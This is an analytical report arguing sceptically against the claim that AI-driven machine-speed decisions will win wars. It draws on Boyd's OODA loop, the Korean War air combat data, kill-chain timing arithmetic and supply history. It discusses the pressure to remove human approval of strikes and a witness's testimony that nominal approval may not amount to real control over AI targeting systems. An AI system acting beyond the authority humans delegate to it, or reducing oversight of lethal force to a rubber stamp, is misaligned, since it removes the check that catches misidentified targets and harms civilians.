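# Does faster decision-making win wars? The sceptical case against machine speed

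## What is the claim that machine speed will decide wars?

Machine speed, in military writing, means a pace of sensing, choosing and acting too fast for a human to review each action. Since the late 2010s a number of American officials, officers and analysts have argued that artificial intelligence (AI) will let armed forces fight at that pace, and that a side which does so will beat a slower one. At present a person usually approves an attack before it happens. On this view, waiting for approval will make any army too slow, so armies will have to stop requiring it. This report calls the whole claim the machine-speed premise. Some military scholars doubt it for reasons that predate AI. Armies have invested in speed before, and something else often decided their wars.

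### A drone, a battery and a target

Suppose a small drone is flying ahead of an artillery battery of six guns. Its camera picks up an enemy vehicle under some trees, and the pilot reports it to a headquarters. Staff officers work out what the vehicle is and exactly where it is, check for civilians and friendly troops nearby, and choose a weapon. A commander approves the strike. The battery aims, loads and fires, and the drone stays overhead so the pilot can see whether the shells hit.

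Soldiers call this sequence, from finding a target to striking it and assessing the result, the kill chain. *AI and Warfare*, a chapter in the 2021 final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), describes data passing one step at a time from a sensor, through a series of people, to a weapon. The commission, an advisory body created by the US Congress and chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, expected AI to automate some of the middle stages.

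Decision speed is how quickly a person, staff or machine goes from receiving information to choosing an action. If a pilot's report reaches headquarters at 10:00 and the commander approves a strike at 10:12, the decision took twelve minutes. The time spent loading the guns and waiting for the shells to land doesn't count, because the decision has already been made.

Tempo is the rate at which a force carries out successive actions relative to its enemy, and decision speed is only one part of it. If an artillery battery has to spend an hour moving after every strike to avoid enemy fire, cutting its decision time from twelve minutes to one raises its tempo only slightly.

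A commander can look at one picture of a single vehicle under the trees, so machine speed is not needed there. It might be needed if two hundred drones reported at once and software matched each sighting to a gun and sent out the firing orders within seconds, because no staff could check them all.

Delegated authority is the set of actions that a subordinate or a machine may take without asking first, and it comes in degrees. A battery commander might be allowed to fire at any enemy gun in open fields but have to ask about anything near a village, and an army could set the same limits for software. Another NSCAI chapter, *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, argues that once a human has authorised an attack on a target "or group of targets", a machine can complete the later steps while humans remain accountable. It says the number of steps depends on the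 setting, so a weapon that operates for a long time in a city needs fresh human authorisation more often than one under the sea.

These degrees are usually described by where the human stands in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, the software proposes strikes and the commander approves each one. With a human on the loop, the software goes ahead while the commander watches, ready to stop it. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, also describes a human near the loop, who influences throughout how the system frames a problem, what thresholds it applies and what its objectives are. The Pentagon similarly classifies autonomous weapons mainly by the human operator's role in selecting and engaging targets, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Policy on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

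American forces already use decision-support systems, software that sorts data and proposes targets or plans for a human to approve. One is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that US Central Command used the AI model Claude through Maven in its campaign against Iran.

### Who makes the claim

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then ran the Pentagon's AI centre, made an early version of this claim at a 2019 conference, which VentureBeat covered in *The U.S. military, algorithmic warfare, and big tech*. He said the fight "has to be algorithm against algorithm", and that if the United States sent humans against an enemy's machines, it would run "an unacceptably high risk of losing that conflict". He was comparing having algorithms with lacking them, which is slightly different from comparing faster and slower decisions.

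NSCAI, the commission that held the conference, took up the theme in its *Final Report* of March 2021. The commissioners wrote that defending without AI against adversaries "operating at machine speeds" is "an invitation to disaster". Their examples were cyber attacks, disinformation, drone swarms and missiles, which they said human operators could not keep up with unless machines helped. This claim is narrower than the machine-speed premise because it concerns defence against attacks that come fast or in great numbers. The commissioners still wanted a human commander or operator to authorise the use of autonomous weapons, and they asked the United States to declare publicly that only humans may authorise nuclear use.

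Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, has used much broader language. His AI strategy, a memorandum issued on 9 January (Department of War, 2026), calls military AI a race "for the foreseeable future, and therefore speed wins". He tells the department to "weaponize learning speed" and to manage cycle time and adoption rates as "decisive variables". He also asks it to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means whether an AI system does what its makers and users intend. He offers no evidence for that claim. He also said "Speed wins; speed dominates" in a speech at SpaceX's Texas site, as Lopez reported in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

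Most of these quotations are about procurement, though they circulate as statements about combat. Straight after the phrase "speed dominates", Hegseth told the Pentagon's AI office to define "AI deployment velocity metrics" within 30 days. The memorandum calls for the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and it creates a monthly board that can waive internal requirements. Its aim of turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years" refers to how quickly engineers can develop them. The unclassified text does cover combat in one project, for AI agents that would help "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", but it sets no rule on who approves a strike.

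Hegseth's speech of 30 September 2026, which announced a new command for autonomous warfare, follows the same pattern. He said, "The pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", and Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026) makes clear that he meant the process of buying equipment. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command* quotes a related lesson he drew from Ukraine, that no one type of drone wins wars and that what counts is a system that "maximizes the ability to adapt".

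The battery example shows why it matters to keep these kinds of speed apart. An army that buys the targeting software in 2026 instead of 2029 has adopted AI quickly. If its engineers can rewrite the software in a week after the enemy starts jamming the drones, it adapts quickly. Neither determines how long the commander should take over the vehicle under the trees. An army could adopt AI early and use it for slow, careful planning, and an army with no AI could decide fast by letting battery commanders fire without asking for approval. Adoption also has its own bottlenecks, and Steckler (2026) counts eight in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. So even good evidence that slow adopters fall behind does little to show that human approval loses battles.

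Some people do make the claim about the speed of decisions. The Pentagon's 2023 AI adoption strategy listed "fast, precise and resilient kill chains" among its goals. Annett, a research fellow at the US National Defense University writing in her own name, goes further. She expects differences in decision-making capability and speed to "prove to be decisive", and she wants command structures built for "exercising human authority at machine speed". She would still keep a human in the loop for commitments that risk escalation, with authority shifting between people and machines as the danger changes.

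### The argument in five steps

None of these people sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from their statements and put as strongly as it will bear, it runs like this:

1. AI shortens the time from detecting a target to acting against it.
2. The faster side wins, other things being roughly equal.
3. Human approval is what holds the pace down.
4. Rivals will remove human approval from their own forces.
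5. So AI must receive wider authority to act.

The first step has the best support. A National Academies publication reports that Project Convergence, a series of US Army experiments, showed that automation could bring a tenfold increase in speed. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Military Times, 2026) reports that the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn told a congressional commission in September 2026 that AI had cut decision times in the war in Ukraine from hours to minutes. An army's own trial and a witness's summary are not careful measurements of combat, but few sceptics dispute that automation speeds up decisions.

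Two artillery batteries hunting each other, each with a drone over the other's guns, illustrate the second step. The crew that completes its kill chain first fires first, and the other crew may never fire at all. If one commander takes twelve minutes to approve a strike and the other takes one, the slower crew loses the duel. Theorists generalise from such duels to whole campaigns, usually using the OODA loop, US Air Force colonel John Boyd's model of conflict as repeated cycles of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) says AI gives a military an advantage if it lets that military complete the loop faster than its adversary.

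The third step follows largely from the first. As software takes over identifying the vehicle, fixing its position and choosing the gun, the commander's approval makes up a growing share of the remaining time. The NSCAI commissioners called a rule that a human must authorise every step of a lethal engagement "neither realistic nor desirable". They objected because they feared it would push commanders towards unguided weapons, which need no such approvals and may do more damage to whatever is near the target, a concern that has little to do with speed.

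The commissioners were gloomier about the fourth step. Russia and China had published nothing like Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, and the commissioners thought they would probably not hold to the same standards. A lack of published rules is weak evidence about secretive states, and the commissioners allowed that equivalent rules might exist unseen. American planners have long had this worry. AIwire's *AI Panel Seeks to Define Algorithmic Warfare* (2020) described their concern that China and Russia might give machines more autonomy to undercut American superiority, and Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, had asked what the United States should do if a rival's machines made faster but worse decisions.

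The fifth step of the argument concerns law and policy, and the policy is changing. Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. The same month, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill that would put the phrase about human judgment into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes widening the definition of an autonomous weapon so that the software kill chain counts as a weapon system in its own right.

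### Where the sceptics push

Sceptics mostly dispute the second and third steps. The second assumes "other things being roughly equal", which they say is rare in war. They offer four rival explanations of victory.

Friction is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's word for the accidents, errors, fear, fatigue and uncertainty that make simple things hard in war. On this account, the side that copes better with stuck guns and broken radios beats the side that gives orders faster. In supply, the advantage lies with the side that can keep bringing up shells, fuel and fresh troops, however quickly the enemy picks its targets. Organisation covers how an army trains its people and uses its troops and weapons, including the cover and dispersal that may leave a fast-firing enemy with nothing worth hitting. Political will is the readiness of a government and society to make sacrifices for a war's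 aims, and a country that has it may fight on after the enemy has hit thousands of targets.

The advocates accept some of this. The NSCAI commissioners warned that even with the right technology, the US military would be at a disadvantage if it failed to adopt the right concepts for using it. Few sceptics deny that speed wins some duels. *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, a comment from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, acknowledges that machines can out-fly and out-shoot humans but argues that deterrence still depends on humans' ability to imagine what comes next.

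Sceptics of the third step ask how much approval slows the battery and what it achieves. Finding the vehicle, or driving to the next position, may take longer than approval. Somebody may also notice during the twelve minutes that the vehicle is an ambulance. In the National Academies publication, Lieutenant General Hinote wondered whether automation would really give commanders time back, and whether they would use it well.

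Mysyshyn's evidence makes the third step even harder to defend. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," she told the commission, because a person overseeing several AI systems may lack the time or information to challenge any of them. If so, the machine already has wider authority in practice, whatever the directive requires. Removing an officer who approves every proposal within seconds would save almost no time, while removing one who takes several minutes would save time only by removing the check he is there to make.

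The fourth step can be true even if the second is false. Governments act on what they believe and fear, and a general staff convinced that speed wins will remove its officers from the kill chain whether or not it is right. The NSCAI commissioners foresaw that this pressure might lead states to rush untested systems into service and to favour designs that react faster but leave less time for human oversight. But a rival's decision to remove human approval is a reason to do the same only if removing it helps the rival win. If it doesn't, copying the rival means accepting the same machine errors for no military gain.

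## How is deciding faster than the enemy supposed to win?

The usual explanation of why the faster side should win comes from John Boyd, the US Air Force colonel behind the OODA loop. Boyd never wrote a book. After retiring in 1975, he explained his ideas in slide briefings, which he revised for most of the next twenty years. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (2018), published after his death, reproduces the slides as they stood in August 1987 and his 1995 diagram of the loop. Boyd treats speed as important in the slides, but less so than most summaries of them suggest.

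### A fighter pilot's explanation

The theory began with aircraft design. According to Slightly East of New's *Fast transients?* (2010), until about the late 1960s designers had concentrated on fighters that gained energy quickly, by climbing and accelerating. Boyd wanted a fighter that could also lose energy quickly, and could switch between gaining and losing it sooner than its opponent. A pilot with an enemy on his tail could then slow and turn so abruptly that the enemy flew past him. Boyd called these switches "fast transients".

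The same idea seemed to explain an oddity of the Korean War, in which Boyd had flown the F-86 Sabre. The US Air Force believed that its Sabres had shot down about ten Soviet-built MiG-15s for every Sabre lost, even though the MiG flew higher and accelerated better. As Robinson explains in *The Korean War and the OODA Loop*, Boyd credited the Sabre's bubble canopy, which gave the pilot a better view, and its hydraulic controls, which let him switch from one manoeuvre to the next with little effort.

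In terms of the loop, the Sabre pilot observes the MiG through his canopy. He orients himself by working out what it is doing and what that means for him, decides on a turn, and acts by moving the stick. The turn changes the two aircraft's positions relative to each other, so he has to observe again. If he completes these steps faster than the MiG pilot, the MiG pilot keeps responding to where the Sabre was a moment ago.

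Boyd then extended this to war in general. He wrote that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversaries or, better, get inside their loop. His examples were the Sabres, an Israeli raid of 1976 and the German attack on France in 1940.

### From being late to falling apart

A pilot can lose a dogfight just by reacting too late, but an army can survive many late orders. Boyd therefore had to argue that lateness also causes confusion, and that the confusion breaks the army up.

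Suppose a division's headquarters hears at 10:00 that enemy tanks are crossing a bridge. By 10:40 the staff have sent a battalion to hold the bridge, but the tanks crossed by 10:20 and have reached a road junction to the north. The battalion reports an empty bridge, and another unit reports tanks at the junction. The staff can't tell whether they face one enemy force or two, so they split the battalion to cover both places, and by then the tanks are firing on a supply depot. Every report was true when it was sent. After this happens a few more times, the battalion has orders that contradict each other, its commander stops trusting headquarters, and neighbouring units start acting on their own guesses.

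In Boyd's account, the enemy's staff fail because they cannot form a picture that agrees with events, so they overreact to some things and underreact to others. He wanted to split the enemy into "non-cooperative centers of gravity", parts of an army that no longer work together, and so multiply its friction. He saw a large number of prisoners as one sign of success. Besides speed, his means included deception, ambiguity and novelty, and a force that uses these well might confuse a headquarters that decides just as quickly.

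Boyd called orientation "the most important part of the OODA loop" because it shapes the other three steps. By orientation he meant the picture of the world that people bring to a situation, formed by their culture, experience, genetic inheritance and what is happening around them. In his 1995 diagram, arrows run straight from orientation to action, meaning that a practised crew can act without a separate decision. Boyd wanted armies to become quick in much the same way. Commanders and subordinates who had trained together in many different situations would understand each other with few words, so subordinates could act without waiting for detailed orders.

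The US Marine Corps took up Boyd's ideas in the 1980s. According to a footnote on the loop in its 1989 manual *Warfighting*, which Kratman quotes in *Indirectly Mistaken Decision Cycles*, the side that "consistently completes the cycle faster" gains an advantage that grows with every cycle, until events overwhelm its enemy. The footnote reduces orientation to making "an estimate of the situation" and leaves out deception and shared understanding. INFORMS (2010), a professional society for operations research, published a summary of Boyd that treats "the shorter OODA loop always wins" as a common over-simplification.

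Boyd was lecturing Marine officers the year the manual came out, and he emphasised people and their minds instead. "Machines don't fight wars. People do it and they use their minds," he said in *Discourse on Winning and Losing*, the transcript of those lectures. He also told the class that he advised people who wanted to use his slides as a checklist to burn the slides.

### What a saved minute is worth

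The Marines' footnote implies that finishing sooner always helps. An example with invented numbers shows how much the gain can vary. Suppose the situation a commander is reacting to has the same chance of changing every minute, and changes after T minutes on average. If t minutes pass between the information and the action, the chance that the decision is still valid is exp(-t/T).

If a vehicle stays under its trees for an hour on average, T is 60 minutes. Cutting t from 60 minutes to 30 raises the chance that a strike finds the vehicle still there from 0.37 to 0.61. Cutting t from 2 minutes to 1 raises it only from 0.97 to 0.98. The table gives the same calculation for a target that moves every five minutes and one that moves once a day.

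| Average time before the target moves (T) | t cut from 60 minutes to 30 | t cut from 12 minutes to 1 | t cut from 2 minutes to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.00 to 0.00 | 0.09 to 0.82 | 0.67 to 0.82 |
| 60 minutes | 0.37 to 0.61 | 0.82 to 0.98 | 0.97 to 0.98 |
| 24 hours | 0.96 to 0.98 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 1.00 to 1.00 |

The middle column compares a battery commander who takes twelve minutes to approve a strike with one who takes one minute, generously assuming that the guns fire as soon as he decides. Against a target that moves every five minutes, the faster approval turns a nearly hopeless shot into a good one. Against a headquarters that moves once a day, it gains almost nothing. Cutting a delay from an hour to half an hour does not help against the five-minute target either, because half an hour is still far too slow. In missile defence, where T may be a matter of seconds, any human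 pause may be too long.

Boyd's theory adds that each side can shorten the other's T, which the formula omits. A force that attacks somewhere new every twenty minutes cuts its enemy's T from 60 minutes to 20. If the enemy still takes an hour to respond, its chance of a valid decision drops from 0.37 to 0.05. That could produce the growing advantage the Marines described, but only if the faster side turns its decisions into attacks the enemy has to answer. A headquarters that decides every minute but attacks once a day barely changes its enemy's T.

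### What happened over Korea

Korea was the best-known evidence for the loop, but historians have since discredited most of it. Robinson, who serves in the Australian Army's history unit, repeated the ten-to-one kill ratio in a 2021 book and later withdrew it. He cites Dildy and Thompson, who put the true figure at about 5.8 MiGs per Sabre, and Cleaver, who puts it between 1.1 and 1.5. Cleaver found that the Air Force had counted kills from gun-camera film even when nobody saw the MiG go down. It had also excluded from its combat losses any damaged Sabre that got home, even if it never flew again.

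Dildy and Thompson estimate that Sabres shot down only 1.4 MiGs for each Sabre lost against two elite Soviet divisions, but about nine for each loss against all other MiG units. The Sabre's canopy and controls gave American pilots much the same advantages in view and handling in both cases, so the difference probably came mostly from the MiG pilots' training and experience.

Some MiG losses had nothing to do with anyone's decisions. At very high speed the aircraft could flip into a spin, and a Sabre pilot who was firing at the time might take the credit. Other MiGs were lost outside dogfights. Between January and August 1952, two Soviet divisions suffered almost half their losses while taking off or landing, when Sabres dived on them over their own airfields. Those ambushes were quick, but they involved little exchange of moves and countermoves.

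A defender of Boyd could answer that training and experience are what he meant by orientation, and that the better pilots won because they oriented better. That is fair to Boyd, but it makes the theory very hard to test, because if any advantage of the winner counts as a better loop, no battle could show the theory to be wrong. When the US Army historian Roger Spiller questioned the Korean data in the early 1980s, Boyd replied that the loop had come from work on two American prototypes, the YF-16 and YF-17. Engineers may learn a good deal about building fighters from prototype tests, but such tests are weak evidence for a theory of war.

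### Pilots who declined to race

The MiG pilots also had a different job from the Sabre pilots. They had to stop American bombers, which they could do while avoiding Sabres altogether. Cleaver concludes that they ended the Americans' freedom to bomb at will across North Korea. Mao, meanwhile, rotated Chinese units through the war to give as many pilots as possible some combat experience, and accepted the resulting losses. Much of this would look like failure if judged only by dogfights won.

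Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, warns that people who talk about outpacing an enemy's loop tend to assume that he thinks as they do and has similar information. An enemy who means to outlast his opponent may not care that he decides slowly. Daniels adds that a side can run through its own loop so quickly that it loses touch with what the enemy is doing, when it would do better to wait for the right moment.

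The German fighter pilot Erich Hartmann, whose 352 official kills are the highest total of any pilot, relied on waiting for the right moment to attack. Robinson describes his routine as see, decide, attack, break. Hartmann attacked when he could surprise the enemy and left straight afterwards. If the enemy saw him first, he took what he called a coffee break, pulling away to wait for another chance, because he thought dogfights a dangerous waste of time. One ace's record proves little about pilots in general, and Hartmann could wait only because he could leave, which a crew already under shellfire may not be able to do. Still, his record is hard to square with the rule that the quicker decision cycle wins, since he did so much of his winning by avoiding contests of decision speed.

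Grant Hammond, who edited Boyd's slides, explains that rapidity for Boyd included knowing when to slow down. An army that follows Boyd would want to be able to decide quickly but would often choose not to. That is a reason for fast staff work, but hardly one for a standing rule that removes human approval.

### From one pilot to an army

The historian Martin van Creveld compared the slower side to a chess player who gets one move for every two of his opponent's. But armies don't take turns. While a brigade staff plans tomorrow's attack, its companies are fighting today's and thousands of soldiers are making their own decisions, so doubling the speed of one headquarters does not take away half the enemy's moves. Daniels argues that as more people work in interdependent loops of different lengths, more can go wrong, and a model made for two pilots becomes less useful to a commander.

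Kratman, a former infantryman, draws a further contrast between a single fighter and a large force. A duellist who loses a hand, or a pilot who loses an eye, has almost always lost the fight, whereas a corps commander who loses one percent of his troops asks for replacements and carries on. A pilot's hand moves when he wants it to, but a corps has to move through mud, with frightened soldiers and cautious officers, while hills hide the enemy. Kratman argues from experience and offers no measurements.

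In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) cites critics including Jim Storr (2001) and James Hasík (2013) for the view that the loop offers little beyond tactical fights such as air combat. His examples of conflicts where it offers little are civil wars, insurgencies and nuclear brinkmanship. In a nuclear crisis, it might be a serious mistake for a government to make the other side feel that it can't keep up with events.

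How far this weakens Boyd's argument depends on how the enemy organises his army. If its companies are not allowed to act without orders, a slow headquarters can paralyse all of them, and the scene at the bridge is quite realistic. If they can act on their own judgement, they will cope with late orders much better. So speed should help most against a centralised enemy, which is a narrower claim than that the faster side wins.

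Boyd saw some of these limits. He noted that an attacking force struggles to keep up a fast tempo and hold together when it has to shift its strength repeatedly. He advised defenders to hit such an attack from the flank and strike its supplies until it lost momentum. Against guerrillas, he stressed honest and competent government. If a regime could not manage that, he suggested, "you might consider changing sides".

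### Being wrong faster

Boyd treated each decision as a hypothesis and each action as its test, so an army learns only when the results come back. Suppose that targeting software mistakes tractors for rocket launchers, and that a drone crew needs twenty minutes to confirm what a strike has hit. A battery that fires every twelve minutes will hit two tractors before anyone finds out, and one that fires every minute will hit twenty. Unless assessment also speeds up, a faster cycle lets an army repeat a mistake more times before it can correct it.

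Speed may also make mistakes more likely. Extending the earlier illustration, suppose a staff that takes twelve minutes identifies its target correctly 95% of the time, and one that takes a minute does so 75% of the time. Against the vehicle that stays put for an hour, the chance of a good strike is 0.78 for the slow staff and 0.74 for the quick staff. Against the one that moves every five minutes, it is 0.09 for the slow staff and 0.61 for the quick staff. These figures count a shell on an ambulance as only a miss, which makes the quick staff look better than it should. If software could identify vehicles in one minute as well as people do in twelve, the quick staff would do better against both vehicles, so much depends on how well the software works under fire.

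Daniels worries that pressure to act fast makes bad observation and orientation more harmful, especially when an enemy is hiding things or feeding false data to the sensors. Johnson, an academic at the University of Aberdeen when he wrote, doubts that machine learning can provide orientation at all, because commanders have to judge situations unlike those in the training data. He therefore expects automation to make human judgement more important.

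### What Boyd's defenders reply

Frans Osinga, whose book traces Boyd's reading in science and philosophy, argues that critics have attacked a caricature of Boyd's ideas. According to Johnson's summary of Osinga's 2013 reply, they miss Boyd's contribution to understanding how commanders think. Johnson himself calls the loop a helpful analogy for how commanders and organisations adapt to surprises, and says Boyd never meant it as a rigorously tested model or a complete theory of victory. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, similarly argues that, for Boyd, the real advantage came from disrupting how the enemy understood events, not from speed alone.

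This is a good defence of Boyd, supported by his slides, and it meets most of the objections about waiting and orientation. But it also makes him much less useful to anyone arguing for machine speed. An analogy can suggest where to look for an advantage, but it can't show that an army will win by removing the officer who approves strikes. On Osinga's and Raska's reading, the case for removing him would have to show that he adds nothing to his side's understanding of the battle, or that the delay he causes outweighs the benefit of that understanding.

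Raska thinks AI could bring profound advantages by fusing data and spotting patterns in real time, but he also fears a "digital fog of war", in which several AI systems of uneven reliability reinterpret every event until nobody is sure what is going on. Much of the enthusiasm for faster kill chains concerns the number of targets an army can hit. But Boyd listed targets destroyed as a measure of success in attrition warfare, which he distinguished from the manoeuvre warfare that his loop was supposed to explain.

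Boyd wanted to delegate authority to subordinates who saw a situation as their commander did and could act without asking, but he also expected them to learn from different situations and correct one another. A believer in machine speed could argue that identical software in every battery meets the first requirement, because it would interpret every situation in the same way. But if the software mistakes tractors for launchers, every battery will make the same mistake.

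## How much does faster deciding speed up a war that also needs shells, fuel and troops?

Boyd wrote much more about how quick decisions affect an enemy's mind than about the shells, lorries and crews needed to carry out an attack. An army that decides in one minute instead of twelve still has to wait for all three. How much faster it fights depends on what share of its time it previously spent deciding.

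### Timing one strike

Suppose the kill chain for the battery and its drone in the earlier example lasts 48 minutes, from the start of the drone's search until the pilot knows what the shells hit. The minutes in this table are only illustrative.

| Step | What happens | Minutes | Minutes with deciding ten times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | The drone searches until its camera picks up the vehicle | 20 | 20 |
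| Identify | Staff work out what it is, where it is and who is nearby | 6 | 0.6 |
| Approve | The commander authorises the strike | 4 | 0.4 |
| Assign | Staff pass the target to a battery | 2 | 0.2 |
| Aim | The crews load and point the guns | 1 | 1 |
| Fire | The guns fire | 1 | 1 |
| Fly | The shells travel to the target | 1 | 1 |
| Assess | The drone circles until the smoke clears | 13 | 13 |
| Total | | 48 | 37.2 |

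The decision consists of identifying, approving and assigning, which together take twelve minutes, a quarter of the 48-minute cycle. Software that did all three ten times faster would save almost eleven minutes, and the battery would get through its cycle 1.29 times as fast. If deciding took no time at all, the cycle would still last 36 minutes, so faster deciding alone can never make it more than 1.33 times as fast.

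The same sum works for any chain. If deciding takes a fraction f of the total time and becomes s times faster, the new time is (1 − f) + f/s of the old one, and the gain is:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If deciding takes up a fraction f of a war's length and becomes s times faster, the war as a whole speeds up by a factor of less than 1/(1 − f), however large s becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors barely speed up a program if much of its work has to run in sequence.

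The value of f, the share of the time spent deciding, depends on where the clock starts and stops. If it starts when the pilot's report reaches headquarters and stops when the shells land, the total is 15 minutes. Deciding takes 12 of them, so f is 0.8. Deciding ten times faster cuts the total to 4.2 minutes, a speedup of 3.6 times. A software company could truthfully advertise that figure even though the battery's crews get through only 1.29 times as many targets in a day.

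The case against human approval also looks strongest on the short clock. Suppose software speeds up identifying and assigning but the commander keeps his four minutes. The time from report to impact falls to 7.8 minutes, and removing his approval would cut that by about half. Over the whole cycle, though, it would save four minutes out of about 41.

Amdahl's formula understates the benefit of faster decisions here because it leaves out missed chances. If the target has moved before the shells land, the drone has to start searching again, so slow decisions waste time in the other steps too. By the previous section's formula, a 15-minute response catches a vehicle that moves every five minutes only 5% of the time, while a 4.2-minute response catches it 43% of the time. The slow battery would then score a hit about every 16 hours and the quick one about every hour and a half, or 11 times as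 often. The quick battery would hit 1.5 times as often against a vehicle that stays put for an hour, and 1.3 times as often against a headquarters that moves once a day.

The formula also assumes that the steps follow one another, but in a well-linked force some of them overlap. *Decision Age* (2026), a simulation study of command systems with several sensors, covers a case where delays don't simply add up. In its baseline case, decisions used information that was on average 4.22 seconds old. The interval between sensor readings accounted for 45% of that delay, and the rule that sensors must corroborate one another for 42%. The communication chain, which gets the engineers' attention and the budget, accounted for 13%. A designer could cut the delay most easily by dropping the corroboration rule, but that rule catches faulty sensors.

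### More targets than shells

A faster decision chain also lets a headquarters nominate more targets. But if an army has munitions for only 300 strikes a day, software that raises nominations from 1,000 to 2,000 a day adds no strikes. Daily strikes can't exceed the number of targets staff find and approve, the munitions available, or the missions crews can carry out, and faster deciding raises only the first of these limits. It would help an army that had shells for 300 strikes a day but whose staff could approve only 200 targets, until the staff reached 300.

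An army that can't strike every target on a long list still benefits somewhat from having it, because the commander can pick the 300 that matter most. That benefit comes from choosing better, though, and choosing well may take longer. Advocates of air power also treat speed as one requirement among several. In *Scale, Scope, Speed, Survivability* (2023), the Mitchell Institute, an American think tank, asks the US Air Force to set separate goals for how many kill chains it can run at once, over what area and for how long, how well it outpaces the enemy's countermeasures, and how well the chains hold up under attack.

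Ukrainian officials said in September 2024 that their Avengers program, which searches drone and camera footage for targets, was identifying up to 12,000 pieces of Russian equipment a week, according to CEPA's *The Heart of War*. That is up to about 1,700 a day, though the same howitzer could be counted on several days.

Shells are scarce in the war in Ukraine. In Forces News' *Ukraine 'can't concentrate' forces due to Russia's precision warfare, expert says*, the defence analyst Michael Clarke estimated that Ukraine was using 3,000 to 4,000 shells a day in the summer of 2026 and Russia 10,000 to 15,000. Sam Cranny-Evans of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, describes the old Soviet gunnery tables in the institute's *Russia's Artillery War in Ukraine*. They required twelve howitzers to fire 600 rounds within 15 minutes at infantry spread over 33 hectares. If Ukraine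 still followed those tables, its daily shells would be enough for about six such missions along a front of 1,200 kilometres, and Russia's would be enough for about twenty.

Neither army fights only that way any more, partly because of digital fire control. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine develops automated artillery fire control system KRIP-A* (2026) reports the developer's claim that the system, which automates the preparation of artillery fire, cuts the number of ranging shots several times over and the cost of hitting a target by about 30%. If that is right, the same money hits about 1.4 times as many targets. The developer is describing his own product, but the claim is plausible because better coordinates save shells. A slow staff with good coordinates would get most of the same saving, since it comes from accuracy.

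### Lorries on the road to Moscow

Munitions also have to reach the guns. Martin van Creveld's *Supplying War* (1977), a history of war centred on this problem, argues that historians follow generals' manoeuvres and neglect the transport that determined which manoeuvres were possible.

One of his main examples is the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941. The German tank divisions had radios in their vehicles and commanders used to acting on their own judgement, and they may have been the quickest-deciding large force of their day. In the first weeks they surrounded several Soviet armies. Lorries followed the tank divisions, and an infantry army that relied on some 600,000 horses came after the lorries. The planners expected the lorries to support an advance of about 500 kilometres, after which the railways would have to take over. Soviet track was wider than German track, so engineers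 had to convert the lines as the army moved.

Every quick and successful decision to push on made the supply trip longer. A lorry that covers 200 kilometres a day can deliver a load every day to a front 100 kilometres from the railhead. If the front is 500 kilometres away, the round trip takes five days, so the same lorries deliver a fifth as much and burn more of the fuel they carry.

Army Group Centre, the force aimed at Moscow, took Smolensk in mid-July but did not begin its final drive on the capital until the start of October. In between, Hitler sent much of its armour south towards Kyiv, and many generals later blamed that diversion for the failure to take Moscow. Van Creveld thought supply problems would have kept most of the army group from advancing in August whatever Hitler had ordered.

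One objection is that the Germans did reach the outskirts of Moscow, far beyond the distance their planners had thought the lorries could support. Commanders can exceed supply limits if they accept hunger, breakdowns and abandoned guns. Van Creveld made a similar point about France in 1944, where he thought Allied supply planners had been too cautious and General Patton's army had exceeded their estimates. The historian John Lynn disputed some of van Creveld's figures and generalisations in *Feeding Mars* (1993), but mainly for the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries, so the 1941 case is largely unaffected.

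A more serious difficulty with van Creveld's case is that supply was not the Germans' only problem. Franz Halder, chief of the German army staff, noted in August 1941 that they had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. A badly supplied army might still have taken Moscow from an enemy with no reserves. Van Creveld's case is therefore stronger evidence that supply limited the German advance than that it decided the campaign. Quick decisions produced the great encirclements of that summer, which supports the argument for speed, but they took the Germans only as far as their lorries and the Soviet reserves allowed. American columns also halted for supplies on the way to Baghdad in 2003, though they faced a far weaker army.

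### What the clocks in Ukraine measured

The war in Ukraine is the best modern test because both armies have cut the time between sighting a target and firing at it, and both have run short of ammunition. Most accounts mention two Ukrainian programs, GIS Arta and Delta. GIS Arta, which Ukrainian programmers developed before the 2022 invasion, takes in target locations from drones, smartphones and rangefinders and sends requests for fire to the nearest available guns. Delta began as a shared digital map made by volunteers. It went to the Ministry of Defence in 2023, and the Ukrainian armed forces officially adopted it in August 2024, according to CSIS's *Does Ukraine Already Have Functional CJADC2 Technology?*.

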